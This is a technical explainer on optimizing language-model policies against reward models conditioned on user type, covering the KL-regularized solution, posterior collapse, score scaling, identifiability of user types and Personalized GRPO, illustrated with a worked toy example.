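# Optimizing language-model policies against type-conditioned reward models

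## What a type-conditioned reward is and the three ways to act on it

A type-conditioned reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses based partly on the user's type. A *type* is a group of users who share one set of preferences, so the same response to the same prompt can score high for one type and low for another. Users rarely state their type, so the system has to infer it, usually from a few choices the user has made between pairs of responses.

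The motive for conditioning a reward on user type is that users disagree about what a good answer looks like. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a request to explain a technical concept, where some users want a concise definition and others want detail and examples. Neither group is mistaken, but a model trained on the average of their preferences is optimized for preferences that might not match any real user's.

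Researchers have tried three ways of using a type-conditioned reward to change what a language model writes: training a model that takes the user's type as an input, steering an unchanged model toward the user's type as it writes, and training one model to serve every type tolerably well. All three build on the mathematics of the standard method, which uses one reward for everyone.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

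That ordinary technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. In this step the language model is called the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response.

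The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects choices to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, a person picks y₁ over y₂ with probability

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

People split evenly between two responses with equal scores, and they pick the higher-scoring response 88 percent of the time when the gap is 2 points. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so the zero point can't be determined from comparisons. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, point out that scores of 100 and 50 explain a choice as well as scores of 50 and 0.

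If one user prefers a formal response to a casual one and another prefers the reverse, a shared reward scores the two responses about equally and satisfies neither user, as Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) describe in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that the fitted preference is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback, and they use this result to derive an impossibility theorem for single rewards.

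### Adding the type

A type-conditioned reward r(x, y, z) fixes this by adding the user's type as a third argument. It scores response y to prompt x for a user of type z, and the Bradley-Terry formula still applies, with the same z for both responses.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a short one (S), a detailed one (D), and a mixed one (M) that opens with a summary and adds some detail. There are two types of user.

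| Response | Score for type A | Score for type B | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (short) | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| M (mixed) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| D (detailed) | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |

The last column describes the *reference model*, which is the language model before optimization. Here it produces the three responses equally often. M is a close second for both types. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a type-A user picks S over D 88 percent of the time but S over M only 62 percent of the time. A type-B user picks S over D 12 percent of the time, so one choice is not enough to determine a user's type. If one reward is fitted to the pooled comparisons of equally many A and B users, S and D get the same score and M scores about 0.4 points higher.

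In the toy case z is a label, A or B. Chakraborty and colleagues also use discrete labels. They assume a small number of hidden groups, each with its own reward, and recover the groups from the data with expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting each group's reward. A few labels are easy to reason about, but in *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) object to fixed categories because many people do not fit neatly into any of them.

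In a second form, z is a *latent vector*, a list of numbers with no assigned meaning that an encoder network computes from the user's past choices. Poddar and colleagues use this form in variational preference learning. Their encoder outputs a probability distribution over vectors, and the reward network takes a vector drawn from it as an extra input. Bose and colleagues say that such methods need a lot of data per user and generalize poorly to new users who have given little feedback. Poddar and colleagues got useful estimates from two to eight answers, but their larger language tests simulated only two or four kinds of users, who are much easier to sort than the public.

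The third form describes each user by weights on a shared set of reward functions:

r(x, y, z) = z₁φ₁(x, y) + z₂φ₂(x, y) + … + z_Kφ_K(x, y).

The functions φ are the same for everyone, and training learns them along with the weights. One might track conciseness and another formality. For a new user, the system freezes the φ's and fits only the handful of weights. Bose and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) leave the weights unconstrained and choose each question so that the user's answer narrows them down as much as possible. This reduces the number of questions to between 10 and 20.

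The toy case fits this form too. Let φ₁ be A's column of scores and φ₂ be B's. Weights of (1, 0) then give type A and (0, 1) give type B, while (0.5, 0.5) describes a user with scores of 1, 1.5 and 1, who likes M best. This user is easy to confuse with one who is certainly either A or B, and so does not like M best, but whose type the system can't yet determine. To tell the two apart, a system needs a *type posterior*, the probability distribution over the user's type after seeing some of the user's choices. Lee and colleagues criticize the earlier weight-based methods for settling on one set of weights with no measure of how far to trust it.

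### The best policy for a known type

Suppose for now that the type is known. The natural goal is a policy whose responses earn a high average score for that type, but pushing the score as high as it will go is a bad idea. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and Lambert warns that optimization against such a stand-in tends to overshoot. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference model. For prompt x and type z, the policy π should maximize

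E[r(x, y, z)] − β · KL(π(· | x, z) ‖ π_ref(· | x)).

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses, and it is zero when the policy and the reference agree. The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy to the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

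This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x, z) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y, z)/β) / Z(x, z).

The best policy for type z takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Z(x, z) is the rescaling constant. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing a model's output during generation, includes a short derivation for an ordinary reward, and holding z fixed changes nothing in it. Treat the probability of each response as a variable and attach a multiplier λ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

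r(x, y, z) − β(log(π/π_ref) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π gives π_ref · exp(r/β) times a factor that is the same for every response. That factor must be 1/Z because the probabilities sum to one. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum.

In the toy case, set β to 0.5. For type A, the exponents r/β are 4, 3 and 0, and their exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 1. The reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel. Dividing by the total of 75.7 gives S a probability of about 0.72, M about 0.27 and D about 0.01. Using unrounded probabilities, A's expected reward is 0.72 × 2 + 0.27 × 1.5 = 1.84, compared with 1.17 under the reference model. Type B's best policy is the same with S and D swapped.

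The penalty is why the best policy for A gives the second-best response more than a quarter of the time. Always answering S would earn the full 2 points but incur a penalty of 0.55, for a net of 1.45. The mixture has a penalty of only 0.23 and nets 1.61. With β at 0.1 the policy would choose S 99 percent of the time, and with β at 5 it would barely move from the reference, choosing the three responses 39, 35 and 26 percent of the time.

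The same formula explains how optimizing an averaged reward can end in majority rule, even when the reward model captures the disagreement fairly well. Gârbacea imagines annotators of whom 60 percent prefer direct responses and 40 percent prefer responses with caveats. If each annotator always chooses accordingly, a single fitted reward puts the direct response ahead by log 1.5, or about 0.41 points. If the reference model produces both responses equally often, the optimized policy reproduces the 60/40 split at β = 1. Harder optimization favors the majority more, so the policy gives the direct response 69 percent of the time at β = 0.5 and 98 percent at β = 0.1.

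Adding a constant to all of a type's scores for a prompt doesn't change that type's policy, because the constant cancels out in Z, as Rafailov and colleagues prove for the ordinary case. The missing zero point does matter when judging which of two types is worse off. The toy case assumes that a point to A is worth the same as a point to B. Multiplying the scores changes the policy, and doubling them has the same effect as halving β. Poddar and colleagues found that their learned rewards had vastly different scales for different values of z, so a common β means much harder optimization for some users than for others.

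The formula is easy to compute for three responses, but a real language model has far too many possible responses to sum over, and even estimating Z takes a lot of computation. Developers therefore approach the optimum by training, mostly with three algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes better-than-expected responses more likely and clips the objective so that moving a probability far from its previous value brings no further gain. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the extra network that PPO trains to predict reward and instead compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the exact solution to express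 the reward in terms of the policy, so it can train the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Three routes from the reward to the user

The exact solution gives every type its own best policy. Doing this with a separate model for each user would typically take thousands of comparisons per person, Shenfeld and colleagues estimate, and all those models would also have to be trained and maintained. If z is continuous, covering every type this way is impossible even in principle, because there are infinitely many weight vectors. The three practical routes differ mainly in where the type enters, and therefore in what information about a user the system needs when it answers.

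A *type-conditioned policy* is a single language model that takes z as an additional input. During training, the developers draw many types, let the model respond, and score each response with the reward for the type they drew. At deployment, the system must estimate z from the user's choices and give the model that estimate before it starts its response. The system no longer needs the reward model, because training has already built the reward's effect into the policy's weights.

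*Inference-time steering* leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the reward while the model generates. The simplest version is best-of-N: the system samples N complete responses, scores them all for the user's type, and returns the highest-scoring one. Other versions adjust the probabilities of each next token (a word or part of one). The system again needs an estimate of the type, and it must run the reward model on every request, but a revised estimate takes effect immediately, without retraining. Developers can also steer a model whose weights they cannot change, as Shenfeld and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Human users preferred the personalized responses to the model's default ones 67 percent of the time.

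Both routes depend on an accurate estimate of the user's type. Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that users with minority tastes gain while nobody else loses. This holds in the toy case when the type is right, but a type-A user who receives B's policy gets 0.42 instead of 1.84.

The third way is to train *one policy for all types*. The policy never sees z and needs no information about the user at deployment. Before deployment, though, the developers need a reward for each type and have to decide how to trade one type's satisfaction against another's. Chakraborty and colleagues maximize the reward of the worst-off group. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies how close a single model can come to serving every possible user if it uses more computation at answer time.

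Switching from the first two routes to this one also changes the aim. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat personalization and the representation of a whole population as separate goals, and warn that success at one is no evidence of success at the other. Accurately predicting an individual's preferences, for example, doesn't show how well a system covers the disagreements in a population. The two aims lead to different scores in the toy case. The scores of A and B add up to at most 3, which only M achieves, so no single policy can give both types more than 1.5, whereas a system that knows the type can give each of them 1.84.

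## Checking the reward before optimizing against it

All three routes start from the learned reward r(x, y, z), and policy training can't repair a bad one. If the scores don't change with z, optimizing against them won't make the policy personal. If the scores are on different scales for different types, no single KL penalty will suit them all. If the data fit several sets of types equally well, the policy may serve types that don't exist. Developers can check for all of these faults before they train any policy.

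### Does the reward use the type?

Variational preference learning trains its encoder, which outputs a normal distribution over z, together with its reward network, or decoder, to maximize

E[log P(the user's choices | z)] − b · KL(q(z | choices) ‖ N(0, I)).

Here q is the encoder's distribution for this user, N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution shared by all users, and b is a weight unrelated to the policy's β. The second term penalizes differences between a user's distribution and the shared one. Such differences improve the objective only if z helps the decoder predict choices. Otherwise the optimal solution is to give every user the shared distribution, which makes z pure noise and the reward identical for all types.

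This failure is called *posterior collapse*. Researchers already knew it from variational autoencoders, which the method is based on, and Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, identified it in preference learning. They suggest two causes. First, choices are noisy and ambiguous, and long texts are hard to compress into one vector, so z is unreliable during training and the decoder learns to ignore it. Second, the decoder sees the whole prompt and response, which is often enough to predict the choice without any information about the user.

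In the toy case, a collapsed reward is the pooled reward, which scores S and D equally and M about 0.4 points higher. With β at 0.5, the best policy for that reward chooses M 52 percent of the time and S and D 24 percent each, whatever z it receives. Type A's expected reward is then 1.26, slightly above the reference model's 1.17 and far below the 1.84 possible with a working reward.

Kim and Kim's swap test can detect the problem with little compute. It reverses every choice in a user's comparisons and runs both the original and reversed versions through the encoder. The reversed version describes an imaginary user with the opposite tastes, so the two should get different latent vectors. Kim and Kim tried the test on Pets, a simple dataset in which simulated users compare descriptions of four animals. With the language model Llama-3.2-3B as the base, the mean flipped sign (μ became roughly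 −μ) and the variance stayed the same. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, neither the mean nor the variance changed, so the encoder's output did not depend on which response the user had picked.

A sign flip shows that the encoder uses the choices, but not that it separates the types that matter. In Pets, both types like birds best and rabbits least and disagree only about cats and dogs, so a user whose choices are all reversed belongs to neither type. The test also doesn't show whether the decoder uses z. Kim and Kim checked this by comparing how well the decoder predicted choices from the inferred z and from random noise. In collapsed runs the difference was negligible.

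They also counted *active units*, the coordinates of the latent mean that vary noticeably from user to user. They used UltraFeedback-P, which Poddar and colleagues built from GPT-4's ratings of responses. Each simulated user cares about one quality. The two-type version has helpfulness and honesty, and the four-type version adds instruction-following and truthfulness. With four types, variational preference learning had no active units for either base model at any of the three values of b. With two types, the result depended on b, and the smallest value led to collapse with both models. This counts against reducing the penalty as a cure for collapse, and it fits the explanation that the decoder didn't need z.

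The table shows reward-model accuracy, which is the share of a user's held-out comparisons that the reward model orders correctly. These results use a value of b that suited the older method.

| Data | Base model | One reward for all | Variational preference learning | Swap-guided preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Pets | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
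| UltraFeedback-P, two types | Llama-3.2-3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

In the two-type rows, about 90 percent of the older method's units were active, yet it was no more accurate than a single reward for everyone. Active units show that a latent vector varies between users, but that variation may not contain useful information about them, so a developer should always compare accuracy with that of a reward that has no access to the type.

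Poddar and colleagues reported much better results for their method on two-type data. It scored 75 percent with GPT-2 and 76 percent with Llama-2-7B, while a single reward scored about 50 percent. They removed the comparisons on which all types agreed. Kim and Kim's single reward scores 62 percent, which suggests that their comparisons contain more agreement and that the decoder can therefore predict more of them correctly without z. The base models also differ, so the gap may have other causes.

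The last column shows Kim and Kim's remedy, *swap-guided preference learning*, which has three parts. One is an extra training loss that builds the swap test into the encoder:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the variance and η is a small weight. The loss is zero when reversing the choices reverses the direction of the mean and leaves the direction of ℓ alone.

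The next part passes z through a series of invertible steps, each of which shifts and rescales it, so that the distribution over z can take shapes more complicated than a bell curve. The encoder also outputs a context vector c to guide these steps, and the method splits c in two. Half the difference between c and its swapped version changes sign under a swap and controls only the shifts, while half their sum stays the same and controls only the scaling. The last part uses z to rescale and shift the decoder's representation of the prompt and response, so that a clear signal about the user has a large effect and a vague one has little.

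The method's three parts contribute unequally. On the four-type data with the 8B model, the extra loss alone did not prevent collapse, and accuracy was 57.2 percent. The shift-and-rescale steps alone reached 59.1 percent, and the two together reached 62.1 percent. Adding the third part raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points, but it helped more when Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the choices. In that test, the 3B model reached 61.4 percent with the full method and 58.1 percent without the third part.

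The gains are modest outside Pets, and they depend on how many comparisons each user has answered. When Kim and Kim used two to four comparisons per user instead of up to eight, the advantage over a single reward on the four-type data fell from 4.5 points to 1.2.

### Are the scores comparable across types?

Comparisons leave each type's zero point undetermined, so all of type B's scores in the toy case could be 10 points higher without changing any of B's choice probabilities. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how to rank AI models by users' average satisfaction. They set one reference model's score to zero for every user, which makes the calculation possible but doesn't show which user is better off. An objective that protects the worst-off type would require that information.

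Scale is a separate problem because the gap between two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, unlike the zero point, is meaningful, but it reflects how consistently users pick one response over the other, which can differ from how strongly they prefer it. Suppose type-B users care as much as type-A users but answer in a hurry, so they pick D over S only 73 percent of the time. Their fitted scores are then half as large, at 0, 0.75 and 1. With β at 0.5, B's policy gives D 57 percent of the time instead of 72, and B's expected reward on the true scores drops from 1.84 to 1.67.

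Users who choose the same response every time cause the opposite problem. The best-fitting gap is then infinite, as Aiyer and Shao note, unless something limits it. In a neural network, that limit can come from details such as regularization or when training stops. Perfect consistency is common and means little when each user has given only a few answers.

Poddar and colleagues' remedy is to stop using the raw score. They replace it with the probability that the response beats an alternative from a fixed pool, averaged over the pool:

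r̃(x, y, z) = average over y′ of σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z)).

Any constant cancels, and the score is always between 0 and 1. If the pool contains S, M and D equally often, type A's scores become 0.67, 0.57 and 0.27, and type B's are the same numbers in reverse order, with or without the extra 10 points. The range is much narrower than before, so β has to be smaller. At β = 0.5, type A's policy would now give S only 44 percent of the time.

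In a simulated maze whose users wanted to reach different goals, win probabilities did better than raw rewards and two simpler fixes. Dividing each type's rewards by their average did very badly, which is not surprising because the average depends on an arbitrary zero point and may be close to zero. Dividing by the largest reward worked better, and in a robot-arm task it did about as well as the win probabilities. These were control problems, but in their language experiments Poddar and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy.

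The remedy limits differences in scale without removing them. If B's fitted scores are half the size of A's, the gap between B's best and worst responses is 0.23 after the conversion, compared with 0.40 for A. If A's scores are multiplied by 100, A's gap rises only to 0.67. Reducing extreme differences to mild ones is probably enough to make training stable. Policy training can also normalize rewards within each type.

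The conversion loses the intensity of preferences. Suppose A comes to loathe detailed answers, and D's raw score falls from 0 to −10. Its converted score falls only from 0.27 to 0.17, because a response that already loses nearly every comparison can't lose many more. A harmful answer and a merely tedious one can therefore get similar converted scores.

The converted score also depends on the pool of alternatives. If 80 percent of the pool is short responses, and M and D make up 10 percent each, A's favorite response scores 0.55 and B's scores 0.82, even though both types are served as well as before. The scores differ because A's favorite is now compared mostly with copies of itself, while B's is compared mostly with responses that B dislikes.

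The choice of pool doesn't affect how a single type's win probabilities rank the responses, but it can affect the ranking once those probabilities are averaged across types. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study this average, called the Borda count in voting theory. Using preferences estimated from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, they found that changing the pool could change the ranking of the answers in 20 percent of cases. In half of those cases, moving less than a quarter of the pool's probability was enough to change the ranking. A developer who uses converted scores should therefore fix the pool in advance and use the same one for every type.

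### Can the data reveal the types?

A reward model can use z and have well-behaved scales but still have learned the wrong types, so another check is whether two different populations could have produced the same data.

Two different populations can produce the same preference data if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose a population is half type A and half type B, and each person chooses once between two of the three responses. S and D split evenly, and M beats each of them 60 percent of the time. A population with no types, in which everyone scores S and D at 0 and M at about 0.4, produces exactly the same percentages. Even data from a billion users would not reveal whether the population is divided or shares a mild preference for M.

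*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) proves the general result for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If half the users have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every comparison comes out 50/50 whatever the weights are, so users with strong, opposite preferences produce the same data as users who choose at random.

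They solve this by offering three responses and asking for the best one. M wins 35 percent of these three-way choices in the divided population and 43 percent in the united one, so the two populations can now be told apart. This works because someone who picks S prefers it to both M and D, which reveals something about which preferences go together in the same person.

The theorem that a choice among three identifies the distribution of types comes from econometrics, where Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012. Even with unlimited users, it needs several conditions:

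- The reward is linear in features that the researcher already knows.
- Extreme tastes are rare enough for the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments to determine it.
- The features of the responses vary continuously in every direction around zero.
- What a user sees doesn't depend on that user's tastes.

Several of these assumptions are hard to meet for language models. The weight-based methods of the previous section learn their features from the same data as the weights, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. Chatbot users also write their own prompts, which surely depend on their tastes.

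*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, reports that mixtures of rankings over a fixed list of n items are not identifiable once the number of types reaches (n + 1)/2. With three items, two types are already too many. Three-way choices among S, M and D can therefore rule out the united population, but they can't recover the scores of A and B. Recovering those scores would require users to choose among many different sets of responses.

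Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made a single choice. They grouped the users and trained a policy for each group with a version of DPO. As the theory predicts, three-way choices raised accuracy for the two opposites, from 52 to 58 percent and from 55 to 58 percent. For the third personality, accuracy fell from 65 to 63 percent, while ordinary DPO without groups reached 67 percent. Most of the gap remained between these results and the 71 to 77 percent accuracy achieved when the true personalities were known.

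The other solution is to collect several comparisons from the same user and keep them linked. If everyone in the toy case chooses between S and D twice, 79 percent of the divided population give the same answer both times, compared with 50 percent of the united one. Shirali and colleagues prove that no ordinary estimation method can use anonymous single comparisons to recover how much users differ, but that linked pairs of answers are enough to estimate it. Variational preference learning always uses a set of answers from one user, so the impossibility result for single comparisons doesn't apply to it.

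Estimating how much users differ is still far easier than learning what each one wants. Chidambaram and colleagues show that binary choices determine a user's weights if the comparisons are varied enough, but the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of weights. Their result also assumes that the probability of each choice is known, whereas a real answer is a single noisy draw. Aiyer and Shao prove that even for the simpler task of ranking models by average satisfaction, a user may have to repeat the same comparison a number of times that grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average satisfaction between two models. Real users provide much less data. In January 2024, the public comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each.

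No theorem covers a neural reward model trained on a few answers per person, so the practical check is a simulation. Developers can invent some types, generate choices from them in the same quantities as the real data, fit the model to those choices and see whether it recovers the types. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes such a study for mixtures of Bradley-Terry models. The fit recovered the true values in most settings, but it failed when there were many types with highly correlated scores, and when the choices were very noisy. Correlated scores are a realistic worry for a dataset like UltraFeedback-P, where helpful responses are often also honest.

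## Training a policy that takes the type as input

Once a reward has passed these checks, developers can use it to train a type-conditioned policy.

### The training loop

Poddar and colleagues set out the basic loop in 2024 as part of variational preference learning. For a language model, one step goes like this:

1. Draw a prompt x from the training set and a type z from the prior, the assumed distribution of types across all users.
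2. Let the policy write a response y to x, given z.
3. Score the response with r(x, y, z) and subtract the KL penalty.
4. Update the policy so that responses with better-than-expected scores become more likely for that prompt and type.

At deployment, the system draws z from the encoder's distribution for the user instead of from the prior.

In the toy case, half the draws are type A and half are type B. The loop maximizes the penalized reward averaged over types. Because the policy takes the type as input, a flexible enough network can maximize each type's part separately, without compromising between them. With β at 0.5, the policy should end up giving S to type A 72 percent of the time and D to type B 72 percent of the time, as in the exact solution.

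Like a reward model, a policy can learn to ignore z. It would then optimize the average of the two types' scores (1 for S, 1.5 for M and 1 for D) and choose M 58 percent of the time. Each type's expected reward would be 1.29, well below the 1.84 of a policy that uses z but above the reference model's 1.17, so a rising reward curve would not reveal the fault. A developer can detect it by giving the policy type B's z on type A's prompts and checking whether the responses change.

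With a continuous z, the values drawn in step 1 must also cover the regions where real users' estimates will fall. A standard normal prior may produce many values of z that match no real user, and the reward model's scores for those values are unreliable. In their control experiments, Poddar and colleagues learned the prior's mean and spread during training, which made training more stable and improved the results.

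### Results on simulated robots

The robot experiments used a simpler version of the loop in which the policy generated nothing during training. Poddar and colleagues took a fixed set of recorded movements, drew one z for each recording, and labeled every step with the reward for that z. They then trained the policy on the labeled data with implicit Q-learning, an algorithm for learning from recorded data. The recordings already contained high-reward behavior for each type. In a table-top task, for example, the recorded robot arm put a box in one of two places at random, so the policy only had to learn which place went with which z.

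The type-conditioned policies did well under these conditions. In a maze where users preferred one of two goals, a policy trained on a single shared reward settled on a wrong goal, while the type-conditioned policy did about as well as one that was given the goal. The type-conditioned policy also beat the baseline with ten possible goals. In the table-top task, the baselines picked a location at random, while the type-conditioned policy put the box where the user wanted it.

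Two further tasks, in which a household robot puts objects away, provide less evidence about policy training because they used no trained policy. The robot scored each possible location with the reward model and chose the one with the highest score. The language experiments tested only reward models. The 2024 work is therefore evidence that a policy can use an inferred z to choose among a few behaviors already in its training data, but it does not show whether the same loop works for a language model.

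A later test was less favorable to variational preference learning. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) trained simulated running robots for 12 users with different preferred speeds. On the first task, the method reached an average satisfaction of 0.209, compared with 0.341 for optimizing a separate reward model for each user. It also scored lower on two of the other three tasks and slightly higher on the remaining one, at 0.266 against 0.250. The two methods also learn their rewards differently, so the shared policy may not be the cause of the lower scores.

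### Getting the type into a language model

A robot's policy already takes a list of numbers as input, so developers can append z to that list, but for a language model, which takes text, they have to choose how to represent z.

The simplest way to give the policy the type is to describe it in the prompt, such as "this user likes short answers." This needs no new components, and the user can read and correct the description. However, the description takes up room in the prompt on every request, and it can only express preferences that someone has put into words. A latent vector from variational preference learning has no assigned meaning, so it may not have an accurate description.

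Another option is to convert z into *soft tokens*. A small network maps z to a few vectors the same size as the model's word embeddings, and the system places them before the prompt as if they were words. For a model with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, ten soft tokens hold about 41,000 numbers and take up only ten positions. Because the model's earlier training didn't include such vectors, it has to learn what they mean during policy training, and it may learn to ignore them. A text description carries less of this risk because the model has already learned what the words mean.

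*Adapters* change the model's weights. A low-rank adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. At rank 8, an adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 66,000 parameters, 0.4 percent as many as the matrix. Developers can train one adapter per type, or blend several adapters in proportions given by z. Adapters give the type more influence over the output than a few extra input vectors would. But users of different types need different weights, which makes it harder to process their requests together.

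### Normalizing rewards by type

Whatever form z takes, the same update rule now has to handle rewards from many types. GRPO gives each response an *advantage*, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that response's probability. For a response with reward R, the advantage is

A = (R − μ_G) / σ_G,

where μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group of responses to the same prompt.

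Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, changed the yardstick. Their method, developed at Apple and known as Personalized GRPO, keeps a running mean μ_z and standard deviation σ_z of all the rewards seen so far for each type, and uses them in place of the group's:

A_z = (R − μ_z) / σ_z = (σ_G / σ_z) · A + (μ_G − μ_z) / σ_z.

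The right-hand side splits the new advantage into a rescaled version of the old one and a term that compares the whole group with the type's history.

Suppose a response gets a reward of 0.5. Rewards in its group have a mean of 0.45 and a spread of 0.05, and rewards for its type have a running mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.2. GRPO gives the response an advantage of (0.5 − 0.45)/0.05 = 1. Personalized GRPO gives it (0.5 − 0.4)/0.2 = 0.5. Half of that 0.5 comes from the response scoring above its group's mean, and the other half from the group's mean being above the type's running mean. A response in the same group with a reward of 0.4 gets an advantage of −1 under GRPO and 0 under Personalized GRPO.

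The second term adds some noise, but its effect nearly cancels out over many groups. It is the same for every response in the group, and raising all responses in proportion to how often the policy produces them leaves their probabilities unchanged. The factor σ_G/σ_z, which is a quarter in this example, has a lasting effect. The rewards in this group differ little compared with what is usual for the type, so the variant makes a small update, whereas GRPO scales those differences up to unit standard deviation. The smaller update seems sensible, but it corrects for differences between prompts and has little to do with differences between types.

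Group normalization removes differences between types in the scale and offset of their scores. Take the hurried type-B users from the previous section, whose fitted scores are 0 for S, 0.75 for M and 1 for D. In a group with one response of each kind, the advantages are −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98. They are the same with B's full-size scores of 0, 1.5 and 2, and adding 10 points to every score doesn't change them. By Wang and colleagues' definition, all the responses in a group share one prompt and one user preference, so normalizing within a group doesn't pool rewards from different preferences. This contradicts their argument that GRPO does pool them and so favors the majority. Their objection does apply to algorithms that normalize over a whole batch of mixed users.

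The paper's worked example has the same weakness. It uses three types whose responses pass a test 90, 10 and 50 percent of the time. The paper finds that under GRPO the average size of the advantage is 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, so the type with the 50 percent pass rate dominates training. But if every prompt for a type has that type's pass rate, the group's mean and spread match the type's, and Personalized GRPO produces the same three numbers.

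The method may still work better in practice. The main test used MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings from about 6,000 people. The language model Qwen3-8B received a user's profile and viewing history and had to pick the next film from four candidates. Wang and colleagues report 65.77 percent accuracy for Personalized GRPO and 63.79 percent for GRPO in one comparison, and 75.66 and 71.90 percent in another. They don't explain why the two sets of figures differ. The table gives the second set, along with the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served types.

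| Method | Accuracy | Gap between types |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Personalized GRPO, random type labels | 72.0% | 18.4 points |
| Personalized GRPO, one type for everyone | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| GRPO normalized by type within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalized GRPO, ten types | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

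Using a running average accounts for 1.1 points of the 3.8-point gain, and keeping a separate average for each type accounts for the other 2.7. Random labels should be equivalent to a single type, because every random group has about the same statistics. The two runs still differ by a point, which suggests roughly how much these numbers can vary by chance. Using more types helped only to a limit. Accuracy was 76.1 percent with 25 types, but with 50 it fell to 74.1 percent and the gap between types grew to 26.9 points, probably because some types had too few users for reliable statistics.

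Personalized GRPO still reached 74.3 percent accuracy when half of the labels were random. But the labels only determined which running average to use, and each user's correct profile and history stayed in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that a policy performs well when given the wrong type as input. The experiment also didn't test optimization against a learned type-conditioned reward, because the types were clusters of users by age, gender and occupation, and the reward was mostly for naming the right film.

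The evidence from writing tasks is mixed. Two language models judged the outputs of policies trained with each method. Personalized GRPO won 50 to 56 percent of the comparisons when the task was to describe the next song a user would play, and 67 to 75 percent when it was to write book reviews. However, the "type" in the book task was the number of stars the review was supposed to give, which isn't really a type of user.

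In *From Correctness to Preference*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) calibrate rewards for each user and keep preference separate from task quality. Their method, PARPO, trains agents that plan and use tools. It computes one advantage for how well the agent did the task, normalized within the group as in GRPO, and another for how well the result suits the user, and adds the two with fixed weights. If the raw rewards were added first, a preference score from 0 to 10 would outweigh a quality score from 0 to 1.

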